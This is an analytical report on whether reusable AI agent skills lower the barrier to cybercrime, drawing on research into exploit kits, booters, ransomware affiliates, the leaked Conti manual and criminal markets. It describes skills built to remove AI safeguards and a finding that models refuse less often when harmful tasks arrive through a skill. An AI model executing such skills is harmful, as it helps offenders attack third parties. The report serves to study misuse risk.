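# Does packaging attack know-how into reusable agent skills lower the barrier to misuse?

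## What is an agent skill, and which barriers could it lower?

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an AI agent loads when a task calls for it. An AI agent is a language model connected to a computer so that it can open files, run commands and work through a job in steps instead of only answering questions. People write skills for ordinary work such as filling in forms, reviewing code or laying out a company's slides. Some people also write skills for breaking into computer systems, committing fraud, or removing an AI model's safeguards (its developer's measures against misuse, such as training the model to refuse). The worry is that people can now download know-how that used to take years to acquire, and that some who could never have carried out an attack will start to.

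The worry that packaged attack tools lower the barrier to misuse is older than agent skills. Criminals have rented out exploit kits, web services that automatically tried known software flaws on visitors' computers to install malware. They have also sold floods of internet traffic aimed at a target of the customer's choice, and leased extortion software for a share of the ransom. Each trade raised the question of how many customers were newcomers and how many would have managed anyway.

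### What is in the folder

*Quickstart*, the tutorial on the Agent Skills format's own website, shows how to build a skill that rolls dice. The skill is one text file of under 20 lines in a folder called "roll-dice". The file starts with a name and a short description, which covers requests to roll a die. The body then instructs the agent to generate a random number with a one-line command, using the number of sides the user asked for, so a user who asks to roll a twenty-sided die gets a number from 1 to 20.

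When a session starts, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill on the machine. If a request matches one of the descriptions, the agent loads the full file, then follows the instructions and runs whatever they call for. The designers call this progressive disclosure. They use it because a model works with a limited amount of text at once, and a user may have dozens of skills.

Larger skills add more layers. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a PDF skill whose main file points to a separate file on filling in forms, which the agent opens only when it has a form to fill in. The skill's folder also holds a script that extracts the form's fields, and the agent can run it without reading either the script or the PDF. Because the script is ordinary code, it does the same thing every time.

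The user doesn't have to read any of it either, which is probably the feature of the format that matters most for misuse. An agent applies the skill's instructions, whereas the reader of a manual has to apply them personally. Agents don't always do this reliably, and the dice tutorial warns that some models ignore the instructions and try to answer on their own.

### Where skills come from

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released agent skills on 16 October 2025, according to a security guide to skills from the software company Red Hat. Within weeks, developers had published thousands of skills and written add-ons that let rival companies' agents load them. On 18 December 2025, Anthropic published the format as an open standard, so anyone may build an agent that reads it. The next day, Willison (2025), an independent developer, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite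 heavily under-specified" in the note *Agent Skills*.

More than 70 agent platforms now support the format, including ChatGPT, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and VS Code, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). With that announcement, on 22 October, Anthropic handed the standard to an industry body under the Linux Foundation. An earlier list, Agent Skills' *Client Showcase*, had 33 products, including agents from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and one called Goose that works with any language model. An AI company can close the account of a customer who misuses its model, but the customer keeps the skill folder and can load it into another agent, including one like Goose running an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter without the developer's involvement.

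Publishing a skill takes little more than putting its folder somewhere public. Many authors use GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and others use skill registries, public sites where people can search for and download skills. GitHub (2026) introduced a command that finds a skill, downloads it and puts it in the right directory for the user's agent. GitHub says that it does not verify the skills and that they may contain hidden instructions or malicious scripts.

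The usual figures for agent skills are 1 million skills and nearly 280 million installs. Both come from a single registry, skills.sh, which the cloud company Vercel runs, so they leave out skills that people copy by other routes. The totals also make the typical skill look more widely used than it is. According to *Vercel counts a million skills in seven months* (2026), a summary of Vercel's own report, the top 375 skills account for 62% of installs, and nearly half of all skills have been installed exactly once. A skill's presence on a registry is therefore weak evidence that anybody uses it.

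### Harmful skills and malicious skills

Most security advice about skills deals with malicious skills, which secretly attack the person who installs them, for instance by stealing confidential data. This report is about what Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *HarmfulSkillBench*, call harmful skills. These openly do what their descriptions promise, in violation of AI companies' usage policies. The person who installs a harmful skill is the would-be offender, and the victim is someone else.

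The distinction decides which precautions are any use. Anthropic recommends installing only from trusted sources and reading the files first. Red Hat suggests malware scans, signatures, and running scripts in an isolated environment. All of this protects the installer. It does nothing against a harmful skill, because the installer has read the description and wants what it offers, and a scan for malware may find nothing wrong with a folder of clear English instructions for defrauding pensioners. (One package can be both, of course: a hacking skill that also robs the hacker.)

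Jiang and colleagues based their definition of "harmful" on the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has two tiers. The first covers uses that the policies forbid outright, such as cyber attacks, fraud and weapons development. The second covers legal, medical, financial and similar advice, which counts as harmful when the skill provides for neither human review nor a disclosure that AI produced the advice. A careless tool for screening job applicants can fall into the second tier, but it doesn't teach anyone to hack. Only the first-tier skills for hacking, fraud and removing safeguards bear on the question here. Even many of these are dual-use, since licensed security testers and criminal hackers need much the same instructions.

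Jiang and colleagues claim that "the barrier to harm is substantially lowered" for newcomers because people can install a skill with a single command and run it on their own machines. The claim may be right, but it treats the barrier as a single thing. Their study also counts harmful skills and tests how models respond to them, which doesn't show whether a novice with such a skill gets any further with an actual crime.

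### What stands between a willing person and an attack

The barrier to misuse is everything that stops a willing person from doing harm. Besides knowledge, the person needs tools, a way to reach a target, a way to collect and keep the money, the nerve to act, and a way to deal with the risk of arrest. If the person works through an AI agent, the model may also refuse. Jiang and colleagues found that models refuse less often when the harmful task comes through a skill.

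A folder of text and scripts can supply some of these parts better than others. It can easily include tools, though for many attacks these were already free or cheap. It can also include a procedure, but it cannot provide access. Jones's *Agent Skills*, written about lawful office work for the foundation that now hosts the standard, notes that an agent "still needs the right access and capabilities to perform the task." For example, a skill for handling server failures does not come with a login to the servers. An office worker gets that login from an administrator, but for an intruder, getting it is often most of the work. A folder also cannot supply an accomplice to move stolen money. It may include advice on avoiding detection, but a novice would struggle to tell good advice from bad.

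People can write down some of what they know, but they acquire the rest only by practice. Philosophers, following Michael Polanyi, call this second kind tacit knowledge. A driving manual can explain the clutch well, and a learner who has read it still stalls the car. An agent skill can pass on nearly everything that matters if attacks depend mostly on written knowledge, but if they depend on tacit knowledge it passes on little, and a novice gets stuck as soon as something unexpected happens.

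Skill authors try to move the line between the two. Jones describes a colleague running into an exception that the author had not considered, which then becomes part of the shared skill. Anthropic advises users to have the agent record its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. Some of what one person learned by trial and error is then written down for the next. Unlike a manual, the agent may also contribute judgement from its own training. How to recognise that an unfamiliar situation has gone wrong, and when to give up, seem hardest to write down.

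### A worked example

Suppose an attack has four stages, and a particular novice has the chances below of completing each one after completing those before it. The numbers throughout this example are invented.

| Stage | Chance of success | Most that a perfect package for this stage could multiply overall success by |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining working tools | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Getting into the target | 0.1 | 10 |
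| Using the access | 0.5 | 2 |
| Getting paid | 0.8 | 1.25 |

The chance of the whole attack succeeding is the product, 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, which is 3.6%. A package that makes the tools work every time for the novice raises the first figure to 1.0 and the overall chance to 4%. A package that instead raises the chance of getting in from 0.1 to 0.6 raises the overall chance to 21.6%, six times the original. The last column shows the most a package can do for each stage, which is to make success certain and so multiply the total by one over the old chance. Packaging therefore matters far more when it improves the weakest stage than when it improves one that was nearly solved. One-command installation by itself seems to improve the first row.

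The stages can interfere with one another. If thousands of people run the same package, defenders learn to recognise it, and a novice whose tools now always work might see the chance of getting in fall from 0.1 to 0.08, which would lower the total from 3.6% to 3.2%. The number of attempts also matters. At 3.6%, the novice needs about 28 attempts for each success. If an agent reduces the effort per attempt enough for the novice to try a hundred targets instead of ten, successes rise tenfold even though the chance of success at each stage is unchanged.

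Attempts that take less time help experts too, so a tool can do harm without lowering the skill an attack requires. Suppose an experienced attacker's four chances are 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, for an overall 48.6%. Ten attempts a month yield about 4.9 successes. A skill that halves the time each attempt takes allows twenty attempts, which adds about 4.9 successes. If a novice gets the better package, which helps with getting in, ten attempts a month go from 0.36 successes to 2.16, a gain of 1.8. The novice improves much more in proportion but adds fewer victims. Which effect does more damage overall depends on how many novices there are for each expert, and either could produce a rise in the number of attacks. Evidence that skills have lowered the barrier therefore has to include something about who is attacking.

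### Uplift, and what to compare with what

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a tool than with what was already available to them, so its size depends on the baseline. In the example above, the novice's chance of success rose sixfold, from 3.6% to 21.6%, but the skill may account for only part of that gain, because a novice who has a skill also has an agent to run it. Suppose the agent alone would have raised the chance of getting in to 0.5. Overall success would then have been 18%, and adding the skill would have raised it to 21.6%, a factor of 1.2. Suppose also that the novice could have rented an older ready-made tool years ago, which gives a 0.4 chance of getting in and so 14.4% overall. Compared with that tool, the agent and the skill together raise success by a factor of 1.5.

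The relevant comparison is between a novice using an agent with a skill and the same novice using the agent alone or older ready-made tools. The outcome measured should be whether the novice completes an attack, or at least a stage of one. A more detailed or alarming answer from the agent is a poor measure because the novice may be unable to act on it.

The benefit of adding a skill to an agent also changes over time, and it is not obvious in which direction. Anthropic advises skill writers to start by finding tasks where an agent struggles, then write skills that fill those gaps. Such a skill helps most when the model is good enough to follow the instructions but not yet good enough to do without them. As models improve, some skills will contain only what the agent would have done anyway. A skill that helped a novice one year may add almost nothing the next, even as the novice's overall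 chance of success rises. Skills that contain information a model cannot work out itself, such as recent findings or records of many failed attempts, should stay useful for longer.

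## Did exploit kits and attack-for-hire sites bring in unskilled attackers?

The novice in the last section's invented example could have rented an older ready-made tool instead of using an agent, as real novices have been able to do since the mid-2000s. Criminals rented out exploit kits and sold floods of traffic through websites called booters. Both are often said to have let in people who could not otherwise have attacked anyone. This is probably true of booters. The evidence for exploit kits is much weaker, partly because renters still had to supply a lot themselves, and partly because researchers could count web addresses and malware but not renters.

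### The exploit kit as a business

An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, and an exploit kit bundled several exploits for web browsers and add-ons such as Flash and Java. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes how an infection happened. A victim opened a web page, often on a legitimate site that criminals had broken into, and the page sent the browser through a series of redirects to a server running the kit. The kit identified the browser and operating system and tried a matching exploit. If the victim had not installed the relevant update, the exploit worked, and the server installed whatever malware the kit's customer had supplied.

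Exploit kit authors usually relied more on existing exploit code than on their own. According to Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013), a researcher examined 18 exploits used by the top 20 kits and traced the crucial code in each to something security researchers had published or to an earlier espionage campaign. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reported that the author of Blackhole, the best-known kit, had earned enough from rentals to start buying custom exploits, but he put them into a second kit that cost more and had far fewer customers.

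Sellers of the early kits, which go back at least to MPack in 2006, charged once for a copy, which the buyer then had to install and run on a web server. A copy of the Phoenix kit for one web domain cost $400 in late 2009, and later versions started at $2,200. Blackhole, which led the trade from about 2010 until its author's arrest in 2013, offered customers a server with the kit already installed for $50 for an hour or up to $500 for a month. The rental included domain names, fresh exploits and support. Angler, a leading kit in the years after Blackhole, competed for similar customers with many of the same exploits as its rivals. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) lists three software flaws from 2016 for Angler, and rival kits used two of them.

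The renter still needed visitors and malware. Grier and colleagues found services that supplied the visitors. The customer provided the malware and paid for installations, and the service bought traffic from website owners at $0.80 to $3.00 per thousand visits. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel suggest that it infected 9% to 14% of visitors. At those rates, the traffic would have cost at most about three cents per infected computer, before the middleman's margin. Renters could also buy malware, some of it as customisable toolkits.

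So by 2012 a customer could buy every part of an infection. The kit raised the chance of getting into a computer, the weakest stage in the last section's example, but only for criminals who did not care whose computer it was. Making money from the infected computers was a separate business with its own contacts and risks. A renter who collected banking passwords still had to use them or find a buyer, and the rental did not help with either.

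### What the counts of kits can show

Grier and colleagues started from 77,353 web addresses that Google's Safe Browsing system had flagged for attacking visiting browsers. They added a second feed of malware from servers running the Blackhole and Phoenix exploit kits, which brought the total to just over 10,000 distinct malware files. They ran these files in an isolated environment, grouped them by behaviour, and had analysts name the groups. They used only the Google data to measure each kit's popularity, because the second feed would have overstated the popularity of Blackhole and Phoenix.

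Grier and colleagues found that 47% of the domains where victims started led to a recognisable kit. Blackhole accounted for 28% and the next kit, Incognito, for 10%. Another 49% led straight to a malware file, with no way to tell whether a kit had been involved, so the 47% is best read as a minimum. Burgess (2022), in *Malware and Exploits on the Dark Web*, repeats a much higher estimate, that Blackhole was behind 95% of the malicious addresses found in late 2011. Grier and colleagues' figure is preferable because they collected their own data only a few months later and describe how they did it.

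Kits delivered at least 32 families of malware, and Blackhole delivered the widest range, which suggests that it had many customers. But the number of families may differ from the number of customers. SpyEye, which stole banking details, was itself a toolkit on general sale, so dozens of gangs could have used that one family, and a single gang could also use several families. Some kits may have had very few renters. Grier and colleagues found that 92% of the domains leading to Incognito delivered SpyEye, which surprised them because anybody could buy a kit. These figures don't show how skilled the renters were, or whether they had spread malware by other means before renting.

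### Why bundled exploits were cheap

For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) joined a Russian-language criminal market and read its advertisements from 2010 to 2017. He recorded 38 packages containing 89 exploits. Some packages were standalone exploits for the buyer to adapt, others were built into malware, and six were kits for rent. The averages below are his, except for the last column, which divides one average by the other.

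| Type of package | Packages | Average price | Average number of exploits | Price per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit kit, about three weeks' rental | 6 | $694 | 6.8 | $102 |
| Exploit built into malware | 6 | $1,735 | 1.5 | $1,157 |
| Standalone exploit | 26 | $2,973 | 1.5 | $1,982 |

Allodi attributes the low price per exploit to the number of exploits in each kit and to the rental model, which may let sellers cut their costs drastically. An author who maintains one kit for many renters can spread the work of building and hosting it among them. Extra exploits also seem to have cost renters little, since Allodi found no significant relation between the number of exploits in a package and its price. Kits also contained older exploits. Half of the exploits first sold in a kit attacked flaws that had been public for at least 294 days, compared with 75 days for standalone exploits,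 which lost value as they aged. Old exploits were still useful in kits because so many people delayed installing updates.

The table makes the kits look like a somewhat better deal than they were, because it compares a rental with a purchase. A customer who paid $694 every three weeks would spend about $12,000 in a year, or roughly $1,760 per exploit, which is not far below the standalone price. Long-term renters paid less (Burgess gives Blackhole's 2011 prices as $700 for three months and $1,500 for a year). But for someone trying out the business, the upfront price probably mattered more than the price per exploit, and a kit cost a few hundred dollars upfront while a standalone exploit typically cost thousands.

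Allodi checked 78 of the exploits against the records of the security company Symantec. Among otherwise comparable packages, twice the price was associated with about half the odds that criminals had used the exploit on a large scale. He suggests that low prices may bring in "wannabe-criminals" and so increase attacks overall, but he has no data on the buyers' skill. The same pattern would appear if experienced criminals bought whatever was cheapest.

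Allodi's own route into the market is a reason for doubt. The administrators checked applicants' backgrounds and required proof that they were already active on related Russian hacking forums. Allodi needed about six months, and some Russian, to build a credible identity. The administrators introduced the checks after a prominent member's arrest in 2013 and had relaxed them by 2017, but for at least some years a complete beginner with $400 would have struggled to get in. This is only my interpretation, but the evidence is consistent with exploit kits mostly helping people who were already in the business.

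### Booters

The customer of a booter, or attack-for-hire site, has to do much less. The name comes from "booting" an opponent out of an online game, and the sites also call themselves "stressers", implying that customers use them to test their own equipment. The operator's server tricks other computers on the internet into sending the victim far more data than the victim's connection can handle. The customer sees none of this and only has to find a site, register, pay, and know the target's internet address, according to Smirnova and Holt (2024) in *Exploring and Estimating the Revenues of Cybercrime-As-Service Providers*. Karami, Park and McCoy (2016), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, say that the sites have commoditised this kind of attack, meaning that something that took expertise has become a standard product.

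Hutchings and Clayton (2016), in *Exploring the provision of online booter services*, tried to contact every booter operator they could find. In mid-2014 they listed 63 sites, run by perhaps 40 to 50 people, and received 13 responses from the 51 sites they managed to invite. Of the ten respondents who described themselves, nine were between 16 and 24, and eight were students. Across the 63 sites, the median price of a subscription for up to a month was $4. The cheapest subscriptions typically allowed ten-minute attacks on one target at a time.

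Even some operators needed little skill. Seven of the ten rated themselves as advanced, but one had paid someone $40 to write his website and said "all you really need is a nice-looking theme". Some had started as customers of other booters. *Booting the booters* describes the people who maintain the servers as having mid-level administrative skills and doing tedious, low-status work.

### Who the customers were

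The operator of one attack-for-hire site told Hutchings and Clayton that his customers included people willing to pay well to keep a target offline and "kids who want to feel like they are hackers". Karami and McCoy's earlier analysis of a leaked database from another site supports his description of the second group. The database recorded 48,000 attacks on 11,000 victims in 52 days. Most users were gamers who launched attacks of up to ten minutes, and most victims were game servers and forums.

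The largest direct survey of booter customers is Hyslip and Holt's *Defining the Profile of Potential Cyber Criminals* (2018). They had the email addresses of 51,909 users of 15 booters, wrote to 43,891 of them in December 2016, and got 821 respondents, though only about 235 answered each of the later questions. Respondents could give several motives. The most common were testing systems (138), research (113) and testing their own abilities (109). Others were affecting a game or an opponent (95), attacking for hire (44) and hurting a business competitor (25). When asked about their targets, 135 named their own systems, but 121 named private or commercial websites, 116 named games and 41 named government websites. Of the 235 who gave their gender, 208 were male.

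The survey's skill ratings are weak evidence against the idea that booter customers were unskilled. Asked to rate themselves from "noob" to "expert", 30% of respondents chose the top of the scale and 16% the bottom. But the question was about skill with booters, and a teenager who has used a dozen of these sites may fairly call himself an expert in using them. The self-described beginners also seem to have dropped out, since they made up only 8 of the 233 people whose answers to a later question Hyslip and Holt break down by skill. And about 105 respondents, or 45%, said they had run a booter themselves. That cannot be true of booter customers in general, who numbered in the tens of thousands, when Hutchings and Clayton had found only 63 sites two years before. Either insiders were much keener to answer or some respondents were boasting. *Characterising Cybercriminals* (2022), a review of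 the research on offenders, warns that doubts about self-reported skill limit anonymous surveys of this kind.

Police figures avoid the problem of boasting, but they are biased towards suspects who are easier to catch. Security Magazine, summarising a report on young offenders, gives the average age of suspects in cybercrime investigations in 2015 as 17, against 37 in drugs cases. The report also claims that the skills barrier to cybercrime is lower than ever. Cheap services drawing in teenagers could explain the low average age, but so could teenagers being worse at hiding than professionals.

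### More attackers, or more attacks?

To show that booters created offenders, we would need to know how many people launched attacks who would never have done so without booters. Researchers have only counts of accounts and attacks, and it is hard to infer the number of people from either.

Attack counts are the more reliable of the two. From 2014 onwards, Collier, Thomas and colleagues ran a median of 65 decoy computers that posed as the machines booters abuse and recorded the resulting attacks. A decoy can log the victim's address but not who paid, and customers differ too much to work out the number of attackers from the number of attacks. Among seven operators who gave Hutchings and Clayton figures for an average month, attacks per account ranged from 10 to 483, with an average of 91. At those extremes, 100,000 attacks in a month could come from 10,000 customers or from about 200.

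Account counts, by contrast, overstate the number of attackers. Of the 42 booters that Smirnova and Holt studied in 2019 and 2020, 26 advertised a number of clients, the highest being 301,097. It was often unclear whether these were current clients or all clients since the site opened, and not everyone who registers pays. Smirnova and Holt halved these numbers for their revenue estimates, which was a guess. One large site, webstresser.org, had more than 151,000 registered users and about four million suspected attacks over three years, or about 26 attacks per user if every registered user launched attacks.

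Many customers also hold accounts on several sites. In Hyslip and Holt's survey, 69 of 236 respondents had used or joined five or more booters, and 39 had used or joined only one. Counting "five or more" as five, the average is at least 2.8 booters per respondent. If other customers were like them, adding up all the sites' client lists would count each person nearly three times on average.

I think the claim that booters brought in new offenders holds up better than these difficulties suggest. Most of the recorded users of the leaked site were gamers, the price was a few dollars, and the service required no skill. Some of those gamers could presumably have learned to build an attack themselves, but it is hard to believe that thousands would have done so to win a match. The biggest sites had several hundred thousand registrations. Even if removing duplicates and people who were only curious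 cut that number by a factor of ten, it would still leave far more people than the hacking forums are likely to have trained. Most of what they did was petty, but 41 respondents had attacked government websites.

Booters may also have led some customers further into offending. Hutchings and Clayton describe a gradual path from using a booter to running one and sometimes to other offences. Their evidence comes from a handful of volunteers, and they acknowledge that a survey at one point in time cannot establish whether the interest in attacking people came before or after the use of a booter.

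### What the buyer got

Exploit kits and attack-for-hire sites were both sold as running services, and most of the work was upkeep. The domains that hosted exploit kits lasted a median of 2.5 hours, so someone had to keep replacing them. Operators of attack-for-hire sites changed their methods as owners fixed the computers being abused, and reported spending an average of 112 hours a month on their sites. *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (Collier, Clayton and colleagues) describes an illicit economy industrialised around this kind of shared infrastructure, and an earlier version, *Crime is boring*, mentions jobs that go to poorly paid contractors.

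Customers paid to avoid all that, and they learned almost nothing. A gamer who had launched fifty attacks through a booter had learned only how to use its web form. If the site closed, he could not launch more attacks until he found another. A Blackhole renter whose exploits stopped working had to wait for the kit's author to supply new ones.

Agent skills differ from exploit kits and booters. The user keeps the instructions even if the author disappears, but no one has to update them, and they come without a network for flooding a target or a supply of visitors to infect. The agent may make up for some of the missing support by working around things that have stopped working. Booters are therefore good evidence that unskilled people will attack others when someone else does the work for a few dollars, but much weaker evidence about what the same people would do with a set of instructions,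 even one that a machine can follow for them.

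## What did ransomware-as-a-service and criminal marketplaces leave the buyer to do?

Ransomware-as-a-service requires more of its buyers than a booter did, since a booter's customer only had to fill in a web form. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them, but someone first has to get it into the victim's network. The group that writes the software leaves that job to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and give the group a share of each ransom.

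Users of hacking skills are therefore more like ransomware affiliates than like gamers with booter accounts. Affiliates get good tools and, in at least one group, written instructions, but they still have to do a lot themselves.

### Who does what in an attack

LockBit is the best-documented group because British police seized its servers in February 2024. That May, the U.S. Department of Justice (2024) indicted Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian whom it accuses of developing and running LockBit from 2019. The indictment describes how the group worked. It contains only allegations, but investigators had the group's own records by then. A typical attack went roughly as follows.

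1. Khoroshev recruited an affiliate, often on a criminal forum, and provided a control panel, a private web dashboard that ran on his servers.
2. The affiliate got into a victim's network, either by hacking or with stolen logins bought from someone else.
3. The affiliate used the control panel to generate a copy of the ransomware for that victim, then copied out documents and encrypted the victim's systems. A companion tool called StealBit helped with storing the stolen files.
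4. The affiliate left a ransom note, which the LockBit software had usually produced, and negotiated through a chat feature in the control panel. Khoroshev could read these negotiations and sometimes joined in.
5. If the victim paid, it was usually to a Bitcoin address that the affiliate supplied, and the affiliate typically kept 80% and Khoroshev 20%. If the victim refused, the stolen files could go up on LockBit's public leak site.

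LockBit supplied the tools and much of what an affiliate needed to get paid. The affiliate still had to get into the network, the stage where the novice in the first section's invented example was weakest, and then find the files and systems that mattered.

The split of the ransom also suggests that capable affiliates were scarce, since they would probably not have kept four-fifths of the money otherwise. Prosecutors put LockBit's total takings at $500 million or more and Khoroshev's share at $100 million or more, which leaves roughly $400 million for the affiliates. His low share doesn't prove that ransomware is easy to write, because serving one more affiliate cost him very little and he had to compete with other groups. Writing it also took skilled programmers, and the U.S. Department of Justice has since charged a second alleged developer, Rostislav Panev.

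LockBit vetted its affiliates, but it seems to have cared more about trust than ability. Khoroshev demanded identity documents from some of them. Affiliates also paid thousands to join, according to *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, a 2024 announcement by the National Crime Agency, the British agency that led the police operation. At times he tried to recruit affiliates from groups that the police had disrupted, who would already have had experience. LockBit did not enforce its rules strictly. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit apologised and said it had expelled the attacker, but the affiliate stayed, built 127 attacks and collected several ransoms.

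### The Conti manual

In August 2021 a disgruntled member of another ransomware group, Conti, posted its training material on a criminal forum. According to The Record's *Disgruntled ransomware affiliate leaks the Conti gang's technical manuals* (2021), Conti used the documents to teach affiliates how to extend their access inside a hacked company and copy its data before encrypting the files. No earlier case comes closer to an agent skill for hacking, because people who knew how to do the job had written it down for people who knew less.

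Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, had native speakers translate the documents in full. They were working papers, mostly in Russian, with enough grammatical mistakes to suggest they were written in a hurry. Much of the material came from public sources, including an existing Russian manual on attacking corporate networks. Talos nevertheless called the instructions "meticulous and easy to follow", and judged that some people "very new to the malware scene" could use them to compromise a large company's network. The leak also contained a working pirated copy of a commercial program that security testers use.

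This was the opinion of experts who had read the manual but had not watched a novice try to follow it. Experts may not notice what a text leaves out, because they fill the gaps themselves. Some of what Talos reported also counts against this opinion. The manual mainly covers what to do once inside a network, so a reader still needed a way in. It refers to team leads and group chats, so a reader who got stuck probably had somebody to ask. It has the reader do at least one step by hand that Talos had often seen attackers automate, including in Conti's attacks. The leaker later claimed to have held back the group's more private material.

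The nearest thing to a test case is the leaker, apparently a young, low-ranking member based in Ukraine who went by "m1Geelka" and claimed to be interested in IT but not to be a "pentester", someone who breaks into networks. Talos suggests that others in the group may have looked down on the leaker as a "script kiddie". So Conti did take on people with few skills, but it is less clear whether the manual made this one useful. The leaker complained of low pay in one account and of no pay in another. Talos found claims that a Conti pentester earned around $1,500, and people on criminal forums said legitimate work paid better.

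In early 2022, after Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone leaked the group's internal chats as well. Fokker and Tologonov (2022), who analysed them for the security company Trellix, were struck by "how much Conti resembles an ordinary firm". The chats show managers, salaried programmers and testers, and recruiters looking for more. Many of these people worked on software and servers that an affiliate never had to touch, so the chats are better evidence of what it takes to run a ransomware group than of what a reader of the manual lacked. But they do show that Conti kept paying skilled people while it had a manual that amateurs could supposedly follow.

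### Buying a way in

An affiliate who could not break into a network could buy a login instead. Genesis Market, an invitation-only website that ran from about 2018 until police seized it in 2023, sold access to other people's online accounts. Malware on victims' computers had collected their saved passwords, along with the cookies and browser details that websites use to recognise returning customers. Genesis bundled this data and supplied a browser tool to load it, so that the buyer's computer looked like the victim's to a bank or shop. Bundles cost from less than a dollar to several hundred dollars.

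Genesis turned impersonating somebody's browser from a technical job into something a criminal could buy. The buyer still had to choose a victim whose accounts were worth something and move the money out without triggering an alert. Buyers who wanted to attack companies could also use access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access.

In principle, then, a newcomer could buy access from a broker, follow something like the Conti manual, and deploy ransomware rented from a group. If that were enough to carry out an attack, the trade in these products and services should have been large and growing fast.

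### How much was really for sale

van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018), in *Plug and Prey?*, measured that trade on eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, from Silk Road to AlphaBay. These markets are best known for drugs, but they also suit any standard product that strangers can buy once without meeting. If criminals had commoditised the parts of an attack, the parts should have turned up there.

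The team first listed what the main kinds of profit-making cybercrime require, from developing malware to turning the proceeds into usable money, which they call "cash-out". They then labelled 1,500 listings by hand and trained a program to sort the rest, about 44,000 in all. The program put roughly three-quarters of its test listings in the right category, so the figures for the smaller categories are approximate. They estimated sales by counting feedback, which gives a minimum because not every buyer leaves feedback.

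| Category | Listings | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-out, including stolen card details | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked servers | 664 | $286,405 |
| E-mail lists and spam services | 550 | $97,280 |
| Phone services | 261 | $74,587 |
| Malware, including ransomware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Botnets (networks of infected computers) | 125 | $46,904 |
| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 |
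| Remote access tools | 105 | $16,070 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | $12,815 |
| Hosting | 20 | $1,182 |
| Guides and tutorials | 5,049 | $2,620,635 |

The first ten rows are parts that one criminal might sell to another for use in a crime. Cash-out accounts for about 93% of their revenue. Malware, botnets, exploits, remote access tools and malicious apps brought in about $151,000 in total over six years, too little to pay one good programmer for long. The team found nothing on sale for three of the parts on its list, including customer support for victims. It concludes that commoditisation was "a spottier phenomenon" than people had assumed.

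Guides, in the last row, earned about 45 times as much as malware. Van Wegberg and colleagues group them with goods for ordinary consumers, such as stolen Netflix accounts, and point out that buying a guide is not the same as having someone else do the work. The best-selling guides were about Bitcoin deals, making money and scamming. Whether any of them worked is unknown, but plenty of people paid for written instructions. Those buyers would presumably find a skill more attractive than a text file, since an agent carries out some of the instructions for them.

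Sales grew over the period, but more slowly than one would expect if newcomers were assembling attacks from parts. The team cites an FBI estimate that ransomware took more than $1 billion in 2016, while their minimum estimate for all the criminal-to-criminal sales they could see that year was about $2 million. Ransomware profits should have attracted anyone who could buy the parts, so the team infers that some critical parts were still hard to outsource.

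That comparison is weaker than it looks. As the team acknowledges, these markets are a poor place to sell subscriptions or run affiliate programmes, and ransomware-as-a-service is an affiliate programme. Much of the missing trade could have happened elsewhere. Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues (2022), in *Entanglement*, suggest also looking at ordinary forums, where criminals can buy much of the work behind a crime because tasks such as building a website or translating a text need no secrecy. By matching usernames, they found that at least 7.2% of the users of a large public forum on internet marketing had also posted on cybercrime forums.

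Their case study nonetheless supports the idea of a bottleneck. Three users of the marketing forum ran websites that claimed to offer pirated Android apps but installed malware that stole banking details. The malware's operators apparently paid them for each successful installation. So the three had finished malware and a paying partner, and needed only to attract visitors. Their private chats show amateurs who struggled every day to make money from their websites, trying one scheme after another, both legal and illegal.

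### Learning to use bought malware

Hutchings and Clayton, in *Configuring Zeus* (2017), studied what buyers of the Zeus toolkit had to do after the purchase. Zeus, which appeared in 2007, was used to steal banking logins. Buyers did not have to write malware, but they had to write a configuration file listing the websites to target and what to steal from each. They also had to set up a server and find a way to infect people's computers.

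Hutchings and Clayton searched an archive of about 120 criminal forums and found 65 public posts on configuring Zeus, dated from 2008 to 2012. Many came from people who were stuck. One beginner asked whether his entries were in the right format, got no reply, and posted the answer himself the next day with sarcastic thanks. Another had infected a friend's computer but could not get it to appear on his control panel. He posted nearly the same request for help on two forums within half an hour. The only reply Hutchings and Clayton report came from someone who had helped him before and complained that he had never received what he was promised in return.

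Buyers got around the difficulty by copying configuration files. An earlier study of 11,000 Zeus configuration files had found enough overlap to suggest that users were sharing, selling or stealing them, and the forum posts confirm all three. Sellers also responded by offering to do the setup. One reseller advertised Zeus already installed and configured, with 1,000 infected computers, for $250 including the first month and $50 a month after that. Zeus was becoming a commodity, as exploit kits already had.

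The sample of sixty-five posts is small and skewed. Skilled users had no reason to ask for help in public, some posters had their questions deleted once they had an answer, and the archive holds only forums that police had seized or hackers had leaked. We therefore can't estimate from the posts what share of buyers failed, but we can see what kinds of problems stopped beginners. Often the problem was a wrong setting or a missing file rather than a deep secret of the trade. AI agents are good at solving such problems. If troubleshooting made up much of the barrier to using bought tools, then an agent probably lowers it, with or without a skill.

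### Markets full of cheats

Newcomers also had to deal with being cheated. Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, argue that the public chat channels of the time, where people advertised stolen card numbers and kits for building fake bank websites, hardly worked as markets for strangers. "Rippers", who took the money and delivered nothing, were widespread. A buyer could not check a card number before paying for it or know how many other people had bought the same one.

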